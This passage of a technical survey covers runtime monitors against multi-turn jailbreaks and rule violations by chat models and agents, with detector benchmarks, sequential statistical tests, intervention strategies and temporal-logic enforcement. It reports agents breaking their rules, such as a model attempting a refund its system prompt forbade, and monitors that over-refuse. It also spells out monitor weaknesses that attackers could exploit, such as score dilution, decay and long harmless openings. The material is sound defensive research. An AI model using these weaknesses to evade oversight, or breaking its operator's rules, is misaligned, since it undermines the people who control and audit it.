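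The team tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. It had an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of nine other systems. Its recall of 0.83 and precision of 0.86 imply about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. However, some test conversations came from the same collections as its training data, though they were not the same samples, which gave it an advantage the other systems did not have.

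The same study compared two ways of giving the history to general-purpose guard models:

| Model | F1, full transcript | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the four did better with the full transcript than with the last five turns. Albrethsen and colleagues think the harmless turns dilute the signal. The attacks had a median of seven turns, so the last five covered most of a typical attack. The result is a reason to doubt that small guard models use long inputs well, but it doesn't show that a five-turn window would work in a session of several hundred turns.

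### Three signals and a weighted sum

Mishra and colleagues built a detector for the failures they call Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA). It starts with three signals that a person can interpret.

**Drift from the opening topic.** An embedding model turns text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program embeds the user's opening purpose as e₀ and a summary of the conversation at turn t as eₜ. The signal S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ) is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

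**Accumulated disclosures.** The program keeps a graph of the people, organisations and places that the model has revealed something about. Each kind of detail has a sensitivity weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The signal is:

S₂(t) = Σₖ wₖaₖ² / Σₖ wₖᵐᵃˣ

For each entity k, wₖ is the total weight of the details revealed so far, wₖᵐᵃˣ is the highest that total could be, and aₖ is the share of the listed details that the model has revealed. With R3's six details about one person, all equally sensitive, S₂ is the cube of the share revealed, so it is 0.13 after three details, 0.30 after four and 1 after six. The steep rise reflects the idea that a nearly complete profile is much worse than a few scattered facts.

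The formula also has a loophole. If a second person comes up in the conversation and the model reveals almost nothing about that person, the denominator doubles and the score after four details falls to about 0.15. R3's own check avoids this because it counts details for each person separately.

**Falling refusal rate.** The program marks each reply as a refusal (1) or not (0), fits a straight line to the last six marks, and reverses the sign of the slope to get S₃. If the model refused three times and then complied three times, the slope is −0.26, so S₃ is 0.26. A positive value suggests that the user is wearing down the model's resistance.

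The simplest way to combine the signals is to scale S₁ and S₃ to between 0 and 1, then take a weighted sum of all three. The default weights are 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for disclosures and 0.20 for refusals.

The sum performed poorly on the team's benchmark, CRA-Bench, which has 1,200 synthetic sessions of eight turns. Half are attacks and half are harmless sessions on matching topics. The sum had an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of 0.598, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two thirds of the harmless sessions. On a larger version of the benchmark with five families of attack, its AUROC fell to 0.523.

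The scores behind the average differ widely between families. The sum scored 0.985 on harmful requests split into fragments and 1.000 on attacks that wear down refusals, but only 0.159 on accumulated personal details. In that last family, the harmless sessions were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more names and places than the attacks, which were on invented people. The disclosure signal therefore rated the harmless sessions as riskier.

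Drift has a similar weakness. When Mishra and colleagues compared human-written attacks with ordinary chats of the same length, the sum's AUROC was 0.083, because ordinary users change the subject more than attackers do. In interactive fiction, a story may move from a hotel to a ship to a courtroom in an hour, so distance from the opening topic would be nearly useless.

Better weights help only a little. A search over possible weights raised AUROC to 0.784 on the five-family version, but the best combination put 95% of the weight on the refusal signal. That signal is crude because it relies on keywords. Its labels agreed with those of Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of 200 excerpts.

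### Replacing the sum with a small network

CRA-Net is a recurrent network with about 52,000 parameters. At each turn it receives eight numbers: the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly mentioned entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from any existing single-turn filter. Unlike the weighted sum, it can learn that drift matters more when disclosures are also rising.

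During training, every turn carries the label of its whole session. Later turns count more, which makes sense because the opening turns of an attack often look harmless. The team also trained a second network to predict the session's length from CRA-Net's state, while training CRA-Net to make that prediction fail. This discourages CRA-Net from treating sessions as attacks just because they are long. A variant, CRA-Net DA, applies the same method to the attack family, so that it relies less on clues specific to one family.

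| Test | AUROC, CRA-Net | AUROC, CRA-Net DA |
|---|---|---|
| CRA-Bench, original wording | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| CRA-Bench, paraphrased | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Human-written attacks | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| Attack families left out of training, mean | 0.628 | 0.647 |

The first two rows show that part of CRA-Net's near-perfect score came from recognising the benchmark's sentence templates. The variant was somewhat less accurate than CRA-Net on the original wording, but its accuracy did not drop when the wording changed.

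The human-written test had 750 attacks and 222 ordinary chats, each with three user turns, and both networks had trained only on synthetic sessions. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 on this test, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. CRA-Net's result is encouraging for such a small network, but the attacks and the ordinary chats came from different collections, and a detector can exploit differences between them. Qwen3Guard, which scored highest, reads the full transcript, so the test does not show that a recurrent state is more accurate than rereading.

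Qwen3Guard's results vary widely between studies. Albrethsen and colleagues found that a larger version caught only 36% of their attacks. That figure is a detection rate at a fixed setting, so it isn't directly comparable with AUROC, which measures only ranking. The difference is still a reason for operators to test a guard model on their own conversations before choosing it.

The difference between ranking and detection matters for CRA-Net too. At the threshold the team set on synthetic sessions, it caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and raised false alarms in 1.8% of the ordinary chats.

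The weakest results are for attack families that were missing from training. With four families in training and the fifth held out, CRA-Net DA scored 1.000 on attacks that wear down refusals but 0.259 on fragmented requests, meaning it usually rated harmless sessions as riskier than the attacks. Fragmented requests are one of the main reasons to use a learned score. More variety in training helps, since the mean for CRA-Net was only 0.384 with two training families. *TRACE* (2026) argues more broadly that existing multi-turn defences largely learn to match their training attacks and so confuse sensitive but harmless conversations with escalating ones. Its own system scores a benign and a hostile reading of the conversation separately before choosing a response.

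The recurrent design should also be fast, but the published implementation recomputes its signals over the whole conversation at every turn. On an ordinary processor, computing them takes 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn session and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn session. Running the network takes about two milliseconds for all 128 turns.

### Reading the model's own activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing the conversation. The probe adds little computation because the model has to compute these numbers anyway to reply. It also needs no memory of its own, because the activations already depend on everything in the model's context.

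Anthropic tested this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Its researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They set the probe and two separate classifier models to refuse 0.1% of traffic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The probe was nearly as robust to attack as the separate classifiers, and combining the two types improved robustness and reduced computation. The researchers suggest using probes as a first stage to select exchanges for a larger classifier to check.

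Long inputs are harder for probes because a probe scores each position in the text, and averaging these scores dilutes a short harmful passage in a long conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, introduces MultiMax probes, which use only the highest-scoring positions and were more accurate on long inputs than averaging probes. The team's best probes performed about as well as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro while using a fraction of the compute. The work informed probes that Google DeepMind now uses in production against misuse for cyberattacks.

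A probe's training data should include long conversations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that a model's representation of harmfulness shifts during a conversation and often does not align with its representation for single prompts. A probe trained only on single prompts may therefore detect the wrong pattern by turn 30. The study also found that harmful conversations become easier to separate from harmless ones as they progress, so a probe trained on whole conversations could do better.

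Probes have two other limits in a service like the fiction one. An operator who rents a model through an API usually cannot read its activations. If the service drops old messages to fit the context window, the probe loses them as well.

### From turn scores to an alarm

A monitor that scores each turn still has to combine those scores into a decision about the session. Averaging, the obvious method, hides short episodes of high risk. If 19 turns score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is only 0.14. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites a finding that averaging is insufficient by construction.

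Some systems give recent turns more weight. *THRD* (2026) describes a system that combines a score for the current turn, a language model's judgement of the whole conversation and a judgement of earlier replies. *Cognitive Firewall* calls this combined score a time-decayed composite. Decay stops one odd message from affecting the rest of the session, but it also lets an attacker wait for the score to fall. If a score keeps 80% of its weight each turn, only about 11% is left after ten quiet turns.

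A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any turn's score exceeds a threshold avoids dilution and decay, but its false alarms add up over a session, as labelling errors do for a latch.

Accumulating scores is worthwhile only if single turns are weak evidence. *HRGuard* (2026), which describes a system for detecting relationship manipulation, compares alarms based on the current turn, on a cumulative score and on both. The three types of alarm gave essentially identical results in the settings tested, because the attackers' individual turns already scored well above the threshold. An operator should run the same comparison before adding memory to a classifier.

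### A sequential test

When single turns are weak evidence, statistics offers a way to add them up while controlling the session false-alarm rate. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of harmless turns and 20% of turns in an escalating conversation. A flag is then ten times as likely in an escalating conversation, and an unflagged turn is 0.80/0.98 = 0.816 times as likely. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

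- a flagged turn adds ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30
- an unflagged turn adds ln(0.80/0.98) = −0.20

The running total is the log-likelihood ratio. The monitor raises an alarm when this total reaches ln 100 = 4.61, at which point the whole sequence of flags is at least 100 times as likely in an escalating conversation as in a harmless one.

Two flags in the first two turns are just enough. With one unflagged turn between them, the total is only 4.40, so a third flag is needed. Three flags are enough if no more than 11 unflagged turns come before the third.

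With this test, at most 1% of harmless sessions will ever raise an alarm, however long they run. In a harmless session, the expected value of the likelihood ratio stays at 1, since 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. By comparison, a monitor that raised an alarm on any flag would do so in 87% of harmless sessions by turn 100.

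The low false-alarm rate makes detection slow. In an escalating conversation, the total rises by only 0.30 per turn on average, so the test takes an average of 15 to 23 turns to raise an alarm. It would catch only about 8% of attacks that last five turns.

A second problem is that a long harmless opening delays detection. After 100 unflagged turns the total is −20.3, and it then takes 11 flags in a row to reach 4.61. A user could chat harmlessly for an evening and then escalate for many turns before the total got that high.

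### Forgetting the quiet turns

CUSUM, a method that the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954, solves the second problem by never letting the total fall below zero:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is 2.30 for a flagged turn and −0.20 for an unflagged one. Two flags in a row bring G to 4.61, however many unflagged turns came before them.

But CUSUM lacks the bound on false alarms that holds for sessions of any length. Each time G returns to zero, the monitor effectively starts a new test with a new chance of a false alarm. At the same threshold, about 7% of harmless sessions raise an alarm by turn 100 and about half by turn 1,000. In an endless harmless session, two flags in a row are certain to occur eventually.

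A compromise is to run a separate sequential test from every possible starting turn s, multiply its likelihood ratio by 1/(s(s + 1)), and add up the results. Tests that have not started yet count as a ratio of 1. The weights sum to 1, so the 1% bound still holds for any length. The rules compare as follows, assuming that an attack has a 20% flag rate from its first turn:

| Rule | Harmless sessions with an alarm by turn 100 | Flags in a row needed after 100 quiet turns | Attacks caught in the session's first five turns |
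|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 87% | 1 | 67% |
| Sequential test, threshold 4.61 | at most 1% | 11 | 8% |
| Weighted starting turns, threshold 4.61 | at most 1% | 6 | 6% |
| CUSUM, threshold 4.61 | about 7% | 2 | 14% |
| CUSUM, threshold 6.91 | about 0.6% | 3 | 2% |

Every rule that raises few false alarms misses most short attacks, and adding up the flags differently won't change that. The operator needs a classifier that separates harmless turns from escalating ones more clearly.

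*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to a learned score. Before each reply, it reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and estimates the risk that the model is about to comply with an attack. It converts this estimate to log-odds and subtracts κ, the average for harmless conversations. CUSUM then uses the result in place of xₜ.

When G is close to the threshold but still below it, SafeDream also uses a small network to predict how the model's state would change over three more turns. It runs this prediction eight times with messages drawn from attacks and eight times with harmless ones. If the attack messages push G much higher than the harmless ones do, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

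On three benchmarks, SafeDream raised false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. On the largest benchmark, removing CUSUM increased the false alarm rate from 7.9% to 13.8% and recall from 88.7% to 93.8%. When SafeDream simulated only attacks, with no harmless messages for comparison, it raised false alarms in 25.6% of harmless conversations. Shuffling the turns reduced AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633, so their order was useful.

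The conversations in the largest benchmark average only about five turns, so these rates may be much higher in long sessions. Yan and colleagues also tested only one protected model. The system needs access to the protected model's activations and must be retrained for each model family.

### What the 1% bound assumes

The sequential test requires the chance of a flag at each harmless turn to be at most 2%, whatever happened in earlier turns. The turns do not have to be independent, but this condition still often fails. If a user is writing a crime novel, the classifier may flag 20% of the turns, the same rate as in an escalating conversation. The test will then almost certainly raise an alarm eventually. If 5% of harmless sessions are like this, the session false-alarm rate can be about 5% or higher, instead of the calculated 1%.

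A stateful classifier makes this worse. Once an early message has raised its running score, it may flag every later turn, and the test will count that message repeatedly. The operator should either give the test single-turn scores or measure how often the classifier flags a harmless turn right after flagging another.

If the true rate in escalating conversations is lower than 20%, the test will be slower and miss more attacks, but the 1% bound on false alarms will still hold. The operator also has to fix the threshold in advance and measure the 2% rate again after changing the classifier or the language model.

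A simpler method avoids assumptions about single turns by calibrating on whole sessions. The operator runs the monitor on 999 harmless sessions, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of these. A new harmless session from the same population then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds even if some harmless sessions involve crime novels, as long as they are as common in the sample as in actual use. But the guarantee covers only sessions like those in the sample, so it would not hold if users began to have much longer conversations.

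There is some evidence that this kind of simplicity doesn't hurt performance much. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues set a simple threshold using a statistical method called risk control. On mathematical reasoning and red-teaming data, their monitor was competitive with more advanced ones based on sequential tests.

CRA-Net DA's false-alarm rate was very sensitive to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.476, chosen to catch 90% of synthetic attacks, it flagged all the ordinary chats in the team's sample. At 0.492, chosen on 1,000 ordinary chats, it flagged none of them and still caught every attack in the synthetic test. The ordinary chats' scores were so close together that raising the threshold by 0.016 eliminated the false alarms, and a small shift in how users write could bring them back. The team measured the false-alarm rate of zero on the same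 chats it used to choose the threshold, so the rate on new chats may be higher.

### How early the alarm should come

A detector can also raise an alarm too soon. SafeDream counts an early warning as a success. It defines the compliance point as the first turn at which at least two of three classifiers judge the model's reply harmful, and its alarm came 1.06 to 1.20 turns before that point on average. On the largest benchmark, the alarm came 1.11 turns before the compliance point under this definition, but 1.53 turns after it if one classifier's judgement is enough to mark the point.

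Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, treat an early block as an error, because the user may be harmless and the model has not yet revealed enough to cause harm. They define the right moment to block as the first turn at which delivering the candidate reply would give a capable person everything needed to carry out the harmful goal. Blocking later fails to prevent the harm. Under one of their scoring rules, a block at turn 6 gets three quarters of the credit if the right moment was turn 8.

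Under this definition, a monitor must read the candidate reply. Two users may ask the same eight questions, and the model may answer one with general principles and the other with working details. A monitor that reads only the user's messages must treat both sessions alike. Shen and colleagues make this objection to Sequential Monitor, a 2025 design for decomposed requests, and it also applies to DeepContext. THRD judges the replies, but only after the user has received them, so its judgement can affect only the next turn.

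TurnGate, a monitor, rereads the conversation together with the candidate reply and either passes or blocks the reply. To train it, its developers had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, trying different questions and backtracking when the model refused. A separate evaluator marked the turn at which the attacker had enough information to achieve the goal. The developers paired the resulting 8,000 harmful dialogues with 8,000 harmless ones that used similar technical terms. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, first on the labels and then with rewards that penalised blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

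TurnGate detected hidden intent substantially better than existing monitors while rarely refusing harmless users, and it also worked against other attack methods and with other protected models. Its idea of "enough information" suits technical instructions, where a procedure is either complete or not, but fits growing emotional dependence less well, since no single reply completes the harm.

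## What to do when the monitor raises an alarm

When the monitor raises an alarm, a service can withhold, replace or add to its own replies, but it cannot stop the user from typing or time from passing. The right response depends on which of these three actions would satisfy the rule and how much each would disrupt the conversation.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's result also means that a monitor that can only halt a system can enforce only safety properties. When it halts a session, it rules out every continuation, including those that would have corrected the problem. Every rule it enforces therefore has the form "the session must never begin with one of these sequences of messages", which is the definition of a safety property.

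R1 to R4 are all safety properties, so a halting monitor could enforce them, but users would hate it. Under R1 it would close the session whenever the model tried to continue a stopped scene. Under R4 it would have to close the session just before the three-hour deadline.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied a more capable monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress an output or insert one. For R1, it suppresses the reply and lets the session go on. For R4, it inserts the reminder.

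Edit automata can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, a halting monitor cannot enforce the liveness rule that a source must eventually follow every medical claim. An edit automaton can hold each claim until the model supplies a source and then release both, so the user never sees an unsourced claim.

A useful monitor must also leave compliant conversations alone. One that replaced every reply with "Hello" would enforce R1, R2 and R3 perfectly.

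### Checking a reply before releasing it

To suppress a reply, the service has to check it before the user sees it. Each turn then has five steps:

1. The labeller reads the user's message, and the monitor saves the facts in it.
2. The model writes a candidate reply into a private buffer.
3. The labeller reads the candidate, and the monitor updates a provisional copy of its state.
4. If the copy breaks no rule, the service saves it as the new state and releases the reply.
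5. Otherwise, the service discards both the copy and the candidate, and tries something else.

Suppose the model has already revealed a person's name, employer and age, and the candidate reply mentions their car. The copy now contains four details, so the service withholds the reply under R3, but the saved state still contains three. If the monitor had kept the copy, it would treat every later reply as a violation because of a detail the user never saw.

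Xiao and colleagues use the same method for tool calls. Their monitor removes a rejected call from its trace and also checks a tool's result before the agent receives it. But withholding a result does not undo what the tool did, so a check that runs after a tool issues a refund cannot stop the refund.

The service may crash between saving the state and sending the reply, so the order matters. For R3, it should save first, so that at worst the monitor counts a detail the user never received. For R4, it should record a reminder only after sending it, because a repeated reminder is better than a missing one.

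Buffering conflicts with streaming, in which the user watches the reply appear word by word. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits six seconds for a buffered 300-token reply, plus the labelling time, before seeing anything. If the service instead streams the reply and then replaces it with an apology, the user may already have read the fourth detail, so the monitor has to count anything that appeared on the screen, even briefly.

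The saved state can show when buffering is unnecessary. If consent is active after the user's message, no reply can break R1. If the user has never disclosed being a minor, no reply can break R2. In both cases, the service can stream the reply and label it afterwards. R3 is harder because a single reply can reveal four details. Holding back one sentence at a time shortens the wait, but a later sentence may complete a detail that an earlier one hinted at.

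### Choosing a response

After withholding a reply, the service still has to give the user something. These are the main options:

| Response | What the service does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | shows a fixed message | the user's question goes unanswered |
| Resample | asks the model for another reply | most new replies may break the rule too |
| Restate | adds the outstanding obligation to the prompt and tries again | the model may ignore it |
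| Switch model | has a different or differently prompted model reply | the tone or quality may change abruptly |
| Human review | holds the reply until a person has read it | slow, and a stranger reads a private conversation |
| End the session | closes the conversation | neither side can recover from a mistake |

Alamdari and colleagues tested three interventions (resampling, restating and switching) on agents in three simulated environments, with tasks that included delivering packages and preparing a meal. The agents received the rules at every step but still broke some. For each rule, the system sampled possible continuations to estimate the chance of a violation within the next three steps, and intervened if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

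Resampling meant generating five outputs and keeping the one with the fewest predicted violations. Restating meant translating the remaining temporal formula into plain English and asking the model to check its answer against the translation. The substitute model was the same language model prompted with only the rules and not the task.

Over 40 runs per method, every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of the three methods, and the agents did about as well at their tasks as before. The improvement varied by model and environment, so an operator should test all three on its own service.

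The prediction step is harder to apply to chat because it assumes that no new input arrives during the three steps. That assumption is reasonable for an agent working alone, but to look three turns ahead in a conversation, the service would also have to simulate the user.

Resampling works best when violations are rare. If each of five candidates independently has a 30% chance of breaking a rule, all five break it 0.2% of the time. If the chance is 90%, all five break it 59% of the time. Labelling errors make this worse. Suppose 90% of candidates break the rule, and the labeller misses one violation in ten but never flags a good reply. If the service checks one candidate and blocks it when flagged, the user sees a violation on 9% of turns. If it keeps sampling until a candidate passes, 47% of the replies it releases are violations, because most candidates break the rule and the labeller misses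 some of them. The service should therefore restate the obligation before resampling, so that fewer candidates break the rule, and limit the number of attempts.

### Telling the model what to do next

A model may repeat a mistake if the monitor blocks it without explanation. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that follow written procedures, such as a company's travel rules. If the agent tries to book a train too early, the monitor blocks the call, quotes the rule ("Check the distance before any booking") and gives the exact call to make first. After each permitted call, it lists any duties the agent still has to complete. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty remains, up to a limit on the number of calls.

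Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed the same task correctly in all five attempts. On retail tasks, the open-weight model Gemma 4 did so 16% of the time with no guard, 19% to 21% with three other guards, and 40% with this one. They attribute much of the difference to guidance, since agents under the other guards often repeated blocked calls. Written advice helped stronger models most. Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to act on it, and did better when the system changed next-token probabilities directly.

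In the second hotel session, the equivalent advice would be "The user stopped the scene at turn 2. Answer outside the story, or ask whether they want to resume." The model can then give the actual time. A fixed refusal would leave a harmless question unanswered.

Putting every rule into the prompt from the start is less precise. Xiao and colleagues compared the options on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

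| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Temporal-logic monitor | 90% | 98% |

The first two guards prevented most violations by refusing many legitimate requests. The temporal-logic monitor had a smaller version of this problem. In the healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the block message, although it was free to do so.

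### When stopping makes things worse

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared a lenient and a strict response on seven models. The models had to follow procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls. Each run was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it followed its rules. Under the lenient response, "block-and-warn", the system blocked a violating call and issued a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged. Under the strict response, "soft-block", the system ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

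| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved five of the seven scores, by up to 0.27. The two models that got slightly worse already had the highest scores without enforcement. Soft-block lowered three scores, because a model cannot correct its mistakes or finish the procedure after the system cuts it off.

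Letting a repeated call through makes sense when the rule may be wrong or a mistake would do little harm. It would be a poor choice for R2, because the model could produce a romantic reply to a minor by trying twice.

Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping can itself cause harm, for example by leaving a transaction half finished. Similarly, if a user has just said that they are in danger, closing the session over a missed R4 reminder would be much worse than the violation. Ending the session is more appropriate when a user keeps trying to extract a real person's details after several refusals.

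### Intervening before a violation

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, describe a system that tries to act before an agent is about to break a rule. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of facts is a state. From recorded runs, the system learns a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one:

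P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i. Adding 1 gives a nonzero probability to possible moves that no recorded run contains. The system then calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if it falls below a threshold θ.

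On household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, the results were:

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it replan | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the same threshold, a warning allowed more than four times as many completed tasks as stopping, but also over five times as many unsafe runs. Early intervention can also cause many false alarms. In the team's driving tests, the system flagged no safe scenarios at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and all at 0.7.

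A similar chain could model R1. Suppose that at each turn after a stop, the model has a 5% chance of wrongly resuming the scene, and the user has a 10% chance of opting in again. The chance of a violation before the next opt-in is then 5/(5 + 10), or one in three. A risk that high would justify adding a reminder to the prompt as soon as the user says stop.

For R1 to R3, prediction avoids some failed attempts but isn't essential, because the service can check each reply before releasing it. Prediction is more valuable when the harmful event is outside the service's control, such as a car crash. The chain also can't account for anything its states leave out. If the model is more likely to resume a scene it has been writing for 200 turns, the chain's predictions won't reflect this unless the state includes the scene's length.

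### Why guarantees for tool calls do not cover text

The strongest published results are for tool calls. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, had perfect compliance on simulated retail and airline customer service:

| Model | Compliance, unguarded | Compliance, Agent-C | Tasks completed, unguarded | Tasks completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
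| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although its system prompt forbade this. Agent-C looked up the original payment method in the order database and rejected the refund call, and Claude passed the case to a human.

Going back partway through a rejected call requires token probabilities, which commercial models usually don't expose. Agent-C therefore prompts those models again from the start, which uses more tokens. If every attempt fails, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that records the error for the model's next step.

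The 100% follows from the design, since Agent-C forwards a call only after a solver confirms that it complies with the rules. Task completion also rose, which is the more informative result.

This guarantee depends on the structure of a tool call, which lets the program check exactly what the tool will execute. When the model writes to the user instead, Agent-C checks only whether the sequence of calls is allowed to end there, not what the text contains. Anand and colleagues state the same limit for their monitor. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on agents, 82% of the attacks their monitor missed involved no malicious tool call. In some of these, the agent did what the attacker wanted in its written reply.

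The same information can be worded in many ways, so a program that stops the model from writing "Leeds" would still let it write "the city with the Headingley cricket ground". A labeller may recognise both, but the service can then guarantee only that it releases no reply the labeller marks as a violation. If the labeller misses 5% of violations, the whole system misses them too.

An operator can recover part of the stronger guarantee by moving sensitive steps into tools. If the six details in R3 are in a database, the model can request them one at a time, and the monitor can block the fourth request. The model then cannot reveal a fourth detail unless it learned that detail in training or the user mentioned it earlier. For R1, the service can keep the story instructions out of the prompt while consent is inactive, which makes an accidental return to the scene less likely but doesn't rule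 it out.

### Clearing a latch and handling appeals

Blocking one reply affects one turn, but a wrongly set latch can restrict a user for the rest of the session. Each piece of stored state needs its own rule for who may change it:

| Stored fact | Who may change it | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| R1: consent is inactive | the user | a new opt-in |
| R2: the user disclosed being a minor | the service or a reviewer | an age check, or proof that the labeller made a mistake |
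| R3: the model revealed a detail | a reviewer | the released text does not contain the detail |
| R4: time of the last reminder | the service | a new reminder |
| A past violation | nobody | a reviewer may add a correction beside it |

The language model should not be able to clear any of these itself, because a user could talk it into doing so. R3's latches should also stay set even if a user promises to forget what they read.

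If every detection under R2 set a latch, slightly more than half of the latches would be wrong at the error rates assumed earlier, so appeals would be routine. A wrongly restricted adult needs to know about the restriction and how to challenge it. During the appeal, the story can continue without romantic content, which is a small inconvenience for an adult and still protects a minor.

The reviewer needs to see the words that set the latch. The version of TRAC that restarts after a violation clears its witness after reporting it, so the service has to save each report. Deciding whether to show the words to the user is harder, because an adult could explain that "I'm only fifteen" was a line of dialogue, but a real fifteen-year-old would learn which sentence to avoid next time.

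A successful appeal can mean two things. If the reviewer finds that the line was fiction, this cancels one detection and proves nothing about the user's age. The monitor should therefore keep a list of detections and clear the latch only when the reviewer has cancelled all of them. If the user passes an age check, the operator has to decide how long the result lasts. The rule always (romantic → ¬(¬adult-confirmed since minor)) restores the restriction after any new detection. At the 0.1% false-positive rate used earlier, that would happen to 39% of confirmed adults within 500 turns. The alternative makes the confirmation permanent:

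- always (romantic → (¬once minor ∨ once adult-confirmed))

This is more convenient for adults, but it fails if a parent passes the check and a child later uses the same session. An operator could make the confirmation permanent for a user who signs in alone, and ask again on a shared device.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose the model has revealed three details about a person, and the user asks, "Does she drive a red Volvo?" If she doesn't, the model can say no without revealing her car. If she does, a yes would reveal the fourth detail, so the monitor withholds that answer. A user who knows how the service works can therefore take a refusal as a yes.

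Databases that answer statistical questions about private records have the same problem. Suppose a database may report the highest salary in a group but must not reveal any one person's salary. A user learns that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Cara is £90,000, then asks for the highest among Ana and Ben. If the answer is lower, Cara must earn £90,000, so the database refuses. But if it refuses only when the answer is lower, the user can infer Cara's salary from the refusal.

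Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a solution in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). The database must use only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, not the secret records, to decide whether to refuse. The user could work out the decision in advance, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. In the salary example, the database refuses the second question whatever the true answer is, because one possible answer would reveal Cara's salary.

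Under R3, the service should likewise refuse every question about the person's car once the model has revealed three other details, whether or not the user's guess is right. This blocks some harmless answers, but it prevents the user from identifying the car by elimination.

The buffered check cannot do this alone, because its result depends on a candidate reply that may contain the secret. The service needs an earlier check that uses only the user's question and the list of details already revealed. The check on the reply is still useful for open requests such as "Tell me more about her", where the model might reveal a fourth detail. If the service withholds that reply and releases another, the user may not notice, although an unusually long delay could suggest that something was withheld.

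## Long role-play: fiction, persona drift and lost context

In ordinary chat, a labeller can usually treat what users type as sincere. This doesn't work in interactive fiction, where the user also writes lines for a character and the model writes as the narrator and everyone else. To label a sentence correctly, the labeller has to identify its *speaker* (the user, the service, the narrator or a character) and its *frame* (inside or outside the story).

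### Who is speaking, and in which frame

Under R1, a request to stop withdraws consent only if it comes from the user. Suppose the user plays Mara, a guest in the old hotel. The story should continue if Mara whispers "Stop!" to her brother on the stairs, but it should stop if the user writes "I need to stop, dinner's ready". A bare "Stop" while someone is attacking Mara could come from Mara or the user, and the simplest solution is to ask, outside the story, whether the user wants a break.

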